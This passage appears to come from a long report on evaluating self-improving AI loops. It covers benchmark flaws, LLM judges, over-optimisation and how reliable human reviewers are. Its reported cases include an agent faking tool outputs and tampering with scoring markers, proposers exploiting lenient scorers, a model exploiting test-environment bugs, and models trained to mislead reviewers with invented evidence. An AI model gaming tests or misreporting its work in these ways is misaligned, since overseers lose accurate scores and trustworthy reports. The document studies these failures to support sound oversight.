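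OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% share of flawed problems is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be flawed. METR found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had wrongly rejected a valid edit, but its sample was small and came from different projects. Human review had also failed to keep these flaws out, even though three experts independently checked every problem before it entered the benchmark.

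OpenAI also found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or solutions from memory, which means the models had seen this material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI soon withdrew that recommendation. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and they marked 249 as broken.

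The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-led review did so in 4.1%. In an improvement loop, missing this flaw lets bad changes go live.

### Work that experts compare side by side

Much professional work has no tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects tasks from 44 occupations, including preparing legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared work by AI models with work by a professional, without being told which was which. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. OpenAI, where the researchers work, also built an automated grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

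The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if it favoured the model's work, 0 if it favoured the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on one comparison is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a coin toss would score 50% on this scale whatever the experts thought. The experts' 70.8% is 20.8 points above chance and the grader's 65.7% is 15.7 points above, so the grader's margin over chance is about three quarters of the experts' margin. An ideal grader could score higher than the experts did.

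Compared with the experts' agreement among themselves, the grader did worse on capable OpenAI models than on other companies' models, a difference that is not visible in the average. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. If the support company used the same model to write and judge the assistant's replies, it should check for this bias.

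The grader also could not reliably grade 12 tasks, for example because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. Better tools could fix that. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that run code, search for evidence or inspect a database before they reach a verdict, whereas an ordinary LLM judge reads an answer once and may accept it because it sounds right. Such tools should help when there is something to look up, such as whether the support assistant issued a refund, but they won't settle whether a reply was too brusque. The agents in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro had similar tools, and they still reported fewer problems than the engineers did.

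OpenAI continues to recommend human experts for grading GDPval, and offers the automated grader as a cheaper stand-in.

### Research that its own reviewers could not settle

Research is even harder to score because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

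Both authors rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This self-review never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the points that the human experts later raised, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a separate tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

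Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected every paper would have matched the experts perfectly. The self-review's verdicts therefore don't show that it was a good evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the AI reviews recognised quality or rejected everything. To find out, they would need some papers that the experts accepted. METR's first study has the same gap, because its reviewers found nothing fit to merge.

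The experts' verdicts have limitations too. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the scores in their reviews, which Kirgis and colleagues have published, are low enough that a modest bias probably didn't change either decision. Two papers is also a tiny sample, although a further run on one of the questions, with a different model and harness, failed in much the same ways.

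### When live users supply the verdict

When offline scores are unreliable, a live test can sometimes replace a person's judgement. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that improves recommendations at the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Its agents propose a change, write the code and try it on live traffic in an A/B test. The system judges the change by what users do, because offline measures of recommendation quality predict their reactions only imperfectly. It also tracks guardrail metrics and rejects a change that makes any of them worse, even if the main metric improves.

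In three weeks the system turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready for launch. The team reports that users spent 0.561% more time in the app as a result. These are the company's own figures, but the method measures the effect on users directly, which none of the offline evaluators above could do.

People still review proposals before any live test, and they have to choose the main metric and the guardrails. That choice matters because time in the app is itself a proxy, and three weeks is too short to catch a slow decline like the one in Facebook's clickbait experiment.

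The design also needs a lot of traffic and quick outcomes, both of which a large video app has. The support company has neither, so it would have to save live tests for the few changes worth the wait.

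## Gamed evaluators, and how to decide that no automated verdict is reliable

A judge's verifier strength holds only for the changes it was measured on, and an improvement loop soon produces different ones. Suppose experts and an LLM judge look at 100 early edits to the support assistant. The experts call 48 good and 52 bad. The judge agrees except on four of the bad edits, which pad the assistant's answers with reassuring detail and get the highest scores. Its strength on this sample is 0.92, well above the 0.70 that Wang and Qi measured for a real judge. But a loop that keeps the highest-scoring edit will pick one of those four.

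Later rounds can be worse, because the proposer models new edits on the ones that were accepted. Suppose the next 100 edits include 30 good ones, 40 that pad the answers and 30 that are bad in ordinary ways. The judge still makes only one kind of mistake, accepting padded answers, but its strength is now 0.43, and 40 of the 70 edits it accepts are bad. Padding was rare in the first sample only because the loop had not yet begun to favour it.

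### Gains from edits that do nothing

A loop can also inflate a score without exploiting any flaw. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when no proposal helps at all. The loop scores the current version and then N candidates, and it keeps a candidate whenever it beats the best score so far. Every version is equally good, so the scores differ only by random error. Among the first i scores, each is equally likely to be the highest, which means that the i-th version sets a new record with probability 1/i. The current version comes first, so the expected number of accepted edits is

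1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N+1).

On average, 2.9 of 25 useless edits would be accepted, and 4.2 of 99. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 100 scores (the original's and those of 99 edits) is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. If the support assistant's test score has a standard deviation of two points from run to run, the company would see about four accepted edits and a five-point gain, but customers would notice no difference.

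Chen and colleagues offer this as a reference point, not a prediction. Real edits are usually tested on the same tasks, so their scores share some random error, which reduces the number that pass by chance. The effect still occurs in practice. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes a loop that developed a program for the game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The best of many saved versions gained between 1.2 and 2.1 points on the random seeds used to choose it, but lost 0.7 points on new seeds. In an experiment by Wang and Qi, the winning prompt scored 20 percentage points higher on the tasks used to pick it than on held-out tasks, even though the verdicts were perfect. They attribute about 11 of those points to picking the winner and the rest to differences between the two sets of tasks, but the sample was too small to confirm either part.

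Retesting the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it removes this kind of inflation. A flaw in the scorer is harder to deal with because it also affects scores on the new tasks.

### Over-optimisation since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied flawed scorers in model training in 2022. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. Gao and colleagues found that as training optimized further for the reward model's score, that score kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this also happened with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. An improvement loop selects edits in a similar way. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that those experiments measured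 true quality with a second reward model that stood in for human labels.

Later work found the same decline without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons. The survey also covers repeatedly collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model. This slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

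Quality can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The damage depends on whether the judge's errors favour something the loop can easily produce. A judge that gives every answer ten points too many does no harm, since it still ranks the answers correctly.

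A loop may find such an error after only small changes. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the usual statistical measure, its outputs had hardly changed since the start of training. On 320 held-out examples, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal phrasing, so a reader who judged by appearance might well have called them an improvement.

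The same thing can happen with a single edit to a prompt. Wahi reports a production case in which an edit introduced vocabulary that an LLM judge favoured, and the judge's approval rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects, measured separately, did not change. An engineer can read a prompt edit, unlike a change to a model's weights, but reading it won't necessarily reveal what it does. Because the prompt stays in place, the edit influences the judge's verdict in every later case.

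### What has happened in improvement loops

The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a program from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of past versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the logs also showed it faking tool outputs and tampering with markers used in scoring. The essay argues that the result stands because the team left verification to humans, outside the self-improvement loop.

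Instructions to the proposer offer limited protection. In harness experiments that Henry Pan described on his own site in May 2026, task-specific answers entered the harness even though the instructions forbade them. A gate based only on the score cannot enforce such a rule.

*Infinity Machine* (2026), on a self-improving research agent, gives a rare count of how often flawed scorers affect results. Proposers exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one iteration. Of the 39 runs that beat their parent version, 8 (about a fifth) owed their gain wholly or partly to a scorer that the team later fixed. That count includes only the flaws that somebody found. The team's operator, not a proposer, discovered one further hole.

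Robots are harder to evaluate because their evaluators are rough models of the physical world. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) concludes from 123 rounds of automated skill discovery that a strong optimiser finds the evaluator's errors before it learns to do the task, and that more capable optimisers find them faster. Chen and colleagues mention a robotics study in which changes repeatedly passed their tests but the target task never succeeded.

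A measurement can suffer in the same way when no loop is running. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, or used strategies that the task disallowed, more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

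| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its human evaluators instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, both from outside the test, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

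The gamed scores looked like success, and in most of these cases somebody discovered the gaming by reading the logs or comparing the score with a second measure.

### What the usual defences stop

Held-out tasks expose edits that help only on tasks the proposer has studied. In *EvoSkill v2* (2026), the program that writes new skills for an agent runs on a machine that never receives the validation or test attempts, or their scores, even if the program tries to get them. Keeping the answers secret does not help, however, if the grader accepts wrong ones. An earlier version of the system found a defect in the grader of SpreadsheetBench v2 and wrote a skill to exploit it.

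Held-out tasks also lose their value once anybody uses them to choose between versions. Chen and colleagues coded 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in selection. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the share was 45%. A stricter acceptance rule can make repeated testing on the same tasks safer. Chen and colleagues cite one, REUSE, that cut the share of false promotions in live experiments from as much as 20.7% to zero.

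Freezing the evaluator prevents the loop from raising its score by changing the standard. It also preserves the evaluator's existing flaws, and strong candidates may eventually all score about the same. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a compromise in which the evaluator stays frozen between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the system tests possible replacements on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. It adopts a replacement only if the results give fair confidence that the replacement is more accurate. It then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from the two evaluators aren't comparable. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that this process can check the evaluator only on what the fixed examples measure. If the support company's examples recorded whether answers were correct but not whether they were kind, a replacement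 could be worse at judging tone and still pass.

Using a different judge for the final report catches biases that only the first judge has. Chen and colleagues give a formula for what gets past it. Let b be how much the first judge overrates a version and λ the share of that bias which the second judge has in common with it. On average,

reported gain = true gain + λ × (increase in b).

Suppose padding raises the first judge's scores by ten points but doesn't help customers. If the second judge has 60% of the same bias, its scores will rise by six points. A judge from another company may still share much of the bias. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same, and judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

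Judges can also differ widely in how strict they are. Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers assess papers by an AI writer that their system had developed, and the reviewers accepted 2%, 29%, 43% and 81% of them. All four accepted its papers more often than a rival writer's, so they agreed on the ranking, but an acceptance rate alone would mean very little. Their agreement also doesn't show that a human reader would rank the writers the same way.

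Refreshing the tests deals with memorised answers and known loopholes. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) uses games because a program can generate new instances of them at a chosen difficulty. It counts a gain as self-improvement only to the extent that the gain persists on instances, difficulties and tasks the agent didn't encounter during refinement. Maintainers also patch existing benchmarks. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Terminal-Bench's release notes now consist mostly of changes that make tasks harder to cheat on. But new tasks don't fix blind spots in the grading criteria if those criteria stay the same. The company also has to run the old version of the agent on the new tasks to tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or an easier test.

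These defences work better together than alone, but even combined they can miss a flaw that every judge shares. Detecting it requires a reference whose errors have a different source from the judges' errors. Chen and colleagues suggest a program that checks the claimed property directly, a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured, or a fixed set of labelled examples.

### The decision procedure

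*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. The steps below test that claim for one evaluator and one kind of change. Their order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the evaluator's strength can't be measured without an agreed reference. If the evaluator fails any step, or nobody has measured that step, a person gives the verdict.

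1. Do competent people agree on a reference? Have several qualified people judge the same sample of changes separately, or name a later outcome that everyone accepts as the standard. Stop if they disagree about which changes are better and no such outcome exists.
2. Does the score arrive before the decision is due? Add the time needed to collect enough cases to the delay before each outcome is known. Stop if the total runs past the deadline, unless an earlier proxy has predicted the outcome well for similar changes in the past.
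3. Does the gain beat a null change? Put several null changes through the same test. Stop if the candidate's gain is within the range that they produce.
4. Is the evaluator strong enough, given the cost of a wrong acceptance? Measure its strength and its rate of wrong acceptances against the reference. Stop if, on a pessimistic reading of those figures, acting on its verdicts would do more harm than good.
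5. Does the agreement hold on changes that the loop has selected? After several rounds, have experts judge a sample of recent edits without seeing the scores. Stop if the evaluator no longer meets the standard set in step 4.

At step 3, the number of candidates matters. The best of 50 edits should either beat the best of 50 null changes or keep its gain in one further test on fresh tasks. *Infinity Machine* reports a typical borderline case, in which a new version scored 0.944 on held-in tasks, against 0.927 for the current one, and both scored 1.000 on held-out tasks. Self-Harness's rule, which requires a gain on one set and no loss on the other, would have accepted the new version. But the gain came from a single run and was within the noise, and the new version doubled the cost. The gate in *Infinity Machine* rejected it, and the paper describes the trade-off as a policy question for a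 human.

A short calculation helps with step 4. Let G be the benefit of accepting a good change, L the loss from accepting a bad one, and s the share of accepted changes that are good. Acting on the verdicts pays on average only if sG > (1−s)L, or

s > L/(G+L).

If a bad change does three times as much harm as a good one does good, s has to exceed 75%. The judge in the earlier table of 100 changes falls short of that even when four in ten proposals are good. The pessimistic reading matters because a judge's errors cluster on particular tasks. When Wang and Qi counted tasks instead of conversations, the upper limit on their judge's rate of wrong passes was about 37% rather than 20%.

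The sample in step 5 has to include rejected edits as well as accepted ones, or the experts would miss any good edits that the evaluator rejected. The highest-scoring edits are the most useful to check, because a flaw in the evaluator would show up in them first.

A judge that passes all five steps may still need retesting later. Wang and Qi count a judge as unmeasured again whenever its model or settings change. Step 5 is also worth repeating when the proposer changes, since a more capable one may find flaws that its predecessor missed. Wang and Qi's platform separates refusals for lack of evidence from rejections and records what was missing, so a person can see which changes are waiting and why.

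### Two changes put through the procedure

The short-answer edit fails at step 1 on tone if experienced support agents split seven to three over which reply is better. Sending the verdict to a person won't help find the right answer, because there isn't one. But somebody has to decide which customers' preferences should count for more, and it is better for a named manager to do this than to leave it to the automated judge by default.

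The company could instead choose an outcome as the reference, such as whether the customer comes back with the same problem within seven days. That passes step 1 but fails step 2, because the live test would take more than three months. If the company wants to decide this month and has never checked whether a faster proxy predicts returning customers, a person has to make a forecast.

A program can still answer part of the question. Everyone agrees that an answer about refunds must state the deadline, and a program can check for it in seconds. The company can reject any version that drops deadlines and let the reviewer concentrate on tone.

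Karpathy's autoresearch does much better. Everyone involved accepts the reference, and the score arrives after five minutes. For step 3, rerunning the unchanged script a dozen times takes an hour and shows how much the score varies by chance. Chen and colleagues' formula gives a rough check on the whole run. It predicts about 6 accepted changes from 700 useless experiments, and Karpathy's agent found 20. For step 4, the score is the quantity the engineers want to reduce, and a wrong acceptance wastes only some computing time. For step 5, the selected changes together also improved a model twice as deep, which was not used to choose them. That result supports the 20 changes as a set, though some may do nothing individually. Once the reruns are done, an automated verdict is good enough here.

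### Thresholds without evidence

Anyone using this procedure must still choose several of its thresholds. No study cited so far establishes how closely experts must agree before their verdict can serve as a reference. There is also no general minimum for verifier strength, and the 5% limit on wrong passes in Wang and Qi's calculation is only a convention.

Step 5 has the least evidence behind it. The legal model lost a third of its accuracy within 30 training steps, while other loops may run for weeks before anything goes wrong. Nobody yet knows how many rounds can safely pass between checks, or how large a drop in agreement should stop the loop. Until there are better data, the cautious choice is to check after the first few accepted changes and to lengthen the interval only while agreement holds.

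## Experiments on people: how reliable human reviewers are

Under the decision procedure, a person judges the change whenever an automated evaluator fails a step. But human reviewers make errors too, some of them similar to an LLM judge's. A company can measure these errors in much the same way as an LLM judge's, by checking how well its reviewers agree, what sways them and how many bad changes they catch.

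### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two support managers, Ana and Ben, separately review the same 100 edits.

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Ana rejects | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 76 edits, which sounds good. But each of them accepts 80% of the edits, so they would often agree even if neither had read a word. If both picked their 80 at random, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the edits and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

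κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here that is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The value is low partly because Ben accepts 12 of the 20 edits that Ana rejects. Whether a doubtful edit passes the gate therefore depends largely on which of them reviews it.

Like verifier strength, kappa depends on the mix of cases. If Ana and Ben had each accepted 50 edits and still agreed on 76, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.52. The whole table is therefore worth keeping along with the coefficient.

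The studies below use two related measures. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works with any number of raters. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, applies to scores on a scale and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the things people rated.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows how misleading agreement rates can be when they aren't corrected for chance. Three experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. At least two of them gave the same answer to 92% of the questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, which makes that correction, was only 0.34. According to the paper, alpha is too sensitive to a single differing answer when there are so few raters. However, the 92% isn't strong evidence of agreement either, because at least two of three people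 answering at random would agree 78% of the time with three options, and always with two.

None of these measures can tell whether the raters are right. Two reviewers who are both impressed by padding may agree perfectly.

### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using written descriptions of each score. They had practised together for 90 minutes and did not know which model had written which reply. Even so, their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

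The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clear a reply was about the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that one colleague gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Each applied their own standard consistently, so reading more carefully would not have made their scores agree.

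The reviewers also disagreed more about replies concerning hallucinations and suicidal thoughts than about replies concerning ADHD. If that pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers disagree most about the topics on which mistakes are most serious.

The psychiatrists may have agreed more than the ICC suggests. The ICC falls when the rated items are similar in quality, and a typical score was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. But replies from two versions of a support assistant that differ by one line of prompt may be even more alike than replies from four different models.

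Agreement also depends on what reviewers judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies to people seeking emotional support on how much each one soothed, reframed and endorsed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsing, and the 95% interval for endorsing ran from 0.04 to 0.64. A company that has measured how well its reviewers agree on accuracy therefore knows little about how well they agree on tone.

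A program is sometimes as good a check as a second panel of experts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a jury of LLMs matched the original expert panels more closely than a second group of human raters did. The comparison is rough because the second group scored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the jury.

### Style, length and flattery

Compar:IA, a French government website, shows users two anonymous AI answers and asks which they prefer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of these votes on 116 models. After controlling for length, language and which model wrote each answer, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds.

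These effects are small on a single vote. Between two otherwise equal answers, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. But many models have similar scores, so adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. One Mistral model fell from third to 24th after an adjustment for formatting alone.

That doesn't prove the voters were wrong. Clear formatting can make an answer easier to use, and the adjusted ranking was not demonstrably closer to external measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

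The same doubt applies to length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in people's ratings than any other feature, although the survey of their priorities had not mentioned it. Some of this was a real preference, since people who asked for shorter replies also gave length less weight in their ratings. People do not always prefer longer answers, however. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), people compared pairs of correct answers to maths and reasoning questions, and strongly preferred a shorter answer that reached the result directly to one that changed course on the way.

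Clinicians can prefer an AI model whose answers they rate as less safe. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 blind comparisons of AI answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for the second least preferred of the twelve models listed. Features such as length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than the safety scores did.

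The percentages are not a fair ranking of the models, because the models were tested on different cases and some had to read heart tracings, which proved especially hard. For a company, the more useful finding is that the same people judged the replies differently when asked which they preferred than when asked whether each was safe.

People may be less biased towards flattering answers than LLM judges are. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured a skew towards such answers of about 50% among people and 75–85% among LLM judges. A human reviewer could therefore correct an LLM judge's bias towards flattery while still sharing its bias towards neat formatting.

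### Wrong answers that convince people

The reviewers in these studies rated whatever the models produced. A loop that keeps the changes reviewers approve could do more damage, because it may select for errors they miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that Gao and colleagues studied. People checked a model's work from before and after this training. In one task, 35 recruits had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, while the model argued for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests for it.

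| Task | Reviewers' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, but people approved them more often. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the reviewers' simple tests. On the questions, guessing at random would give a 50% error rate, so the reviewers were only a little better than chance before the training and, with one reward model, worse than chance after it.

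Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained, and it never gave the passages to the reward models. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. When they fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

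Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. It affects the finding about reviewers less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and people did approve more of the wrong answers, whatever made those answers misleading. An improvement loop could produce a similar result in a different way if its reviewers have little time and cannot look up the facts. If the company's reviewers see only the assistant's reply and not the customer's order, they cannot tell a confident wrong refund date from a correct one.

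### Deferring to the machine

People can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the United States Military Academy and members of the public received advice from an AI. They followed wrong advice in only 9.0% and 3.9% of cases, respectively, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. A reviewer who did the same would keep bad edits out but also reject good ones.

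How readily people defer to a machine seems to depend heavily on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people deferred too readily and four in which they did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did the kind of work they normally do. Researchers often blame time pressure for the effect, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found the evidence inconsistent.

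The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. At an approval gate, approving usually takes one click, while rejecting may mean writing an explanation. A company could make the two equally easy, for example by asking for one sentence either way.

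### Approving by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

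Anthropic had an outside research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had missed. Together they would have blocked 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

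The company ran this test on its own feature, which it was about to turn on by default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the result is bad enough that a company should check before counting a click as a review.

Claude Code users seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to consider. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans also give people more to object to, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a reason to show reviewers a few complete proposals instead of many small ones. For the support assistant, that might mean a weekly session with sample conversations for each edit, rather than an approval button that appears thirty times a day.

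### More changes than people can read

Even attentive reviewers can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

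| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The percentages understate the growth in pull requests without human review, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 after it, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

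The quality measures did not get noticeably worse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although a footnote reports a fall from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work also fell slightly. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that less review was harmless. The merge rate is less informative when review has become more lenient, and a count of reversals misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

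This is one company with an unusually generous budget for AI tools, but open-source projects show a related pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of it, but the gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, which suggests a minority of very active contributors account for much of the gap. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was below 30%.

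He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much review they do and how thorough it is, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. A rule for the support assistant might exempt spelling corrections but not anything about refunds. Without such a rule, which edits get a proper reading depends on how much free time the reviewers have.

### Aids for reviewers

Blind paired comparison, with the two replies in random order, stops a reviewer from favouring an edit because it is new or because she suggested it. It also makes differences in strictness less important, because a reviewer who scores everything half a point lower than her colleague can still choose the same reply.

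Showing answers in random order seems to prevent position bias. On Compar:IA, the answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time. But blinding didn't stop voters from favouring bold text, or clinicians from preferring answers with poor safety scores. None of these studies compared blind and open review of the same material, so the size of the benefit from blinding is unknown.

Written criteria did not produce agreement among the psychiatrists, but were useful with the clinicians, whose separate scores revealed failures that a simple preference would have hidden. Criteria probably work best when they concern something a reader can point to. If the psychiatrists had been asked whether the reply says it comes from an AI, they could hardly have disagreed, and they could then have discussed how much it mattered.

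A critique written by a model might help a reviewer notice a fault she would otherwise miss, or it might lead her to assume that somebody has already done the checking. The closest evidence comes from a study by He and colleagues. As automated review spread at the software company, it replaced some of the human review instead of only adding to it. The growing workload could explain much of that, and the study didn't measure whether reviewers caught more faults with an automated critique than without one. A company can test this by attaching critiques to a random half of a set of edits with known faults. Asking reviewers to record a verdict before they read the critique would keep some of their judgement independent of it.

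Known-bad changes can also test reviewers' attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that the system must block a planted proposal before it takes effect, even if the reviewer approves it. These are recommendations, not trials. Anthropic's experiment suggests that planting errors can reveal inattention, but there is little evidence yet on whether it makes people more careful.

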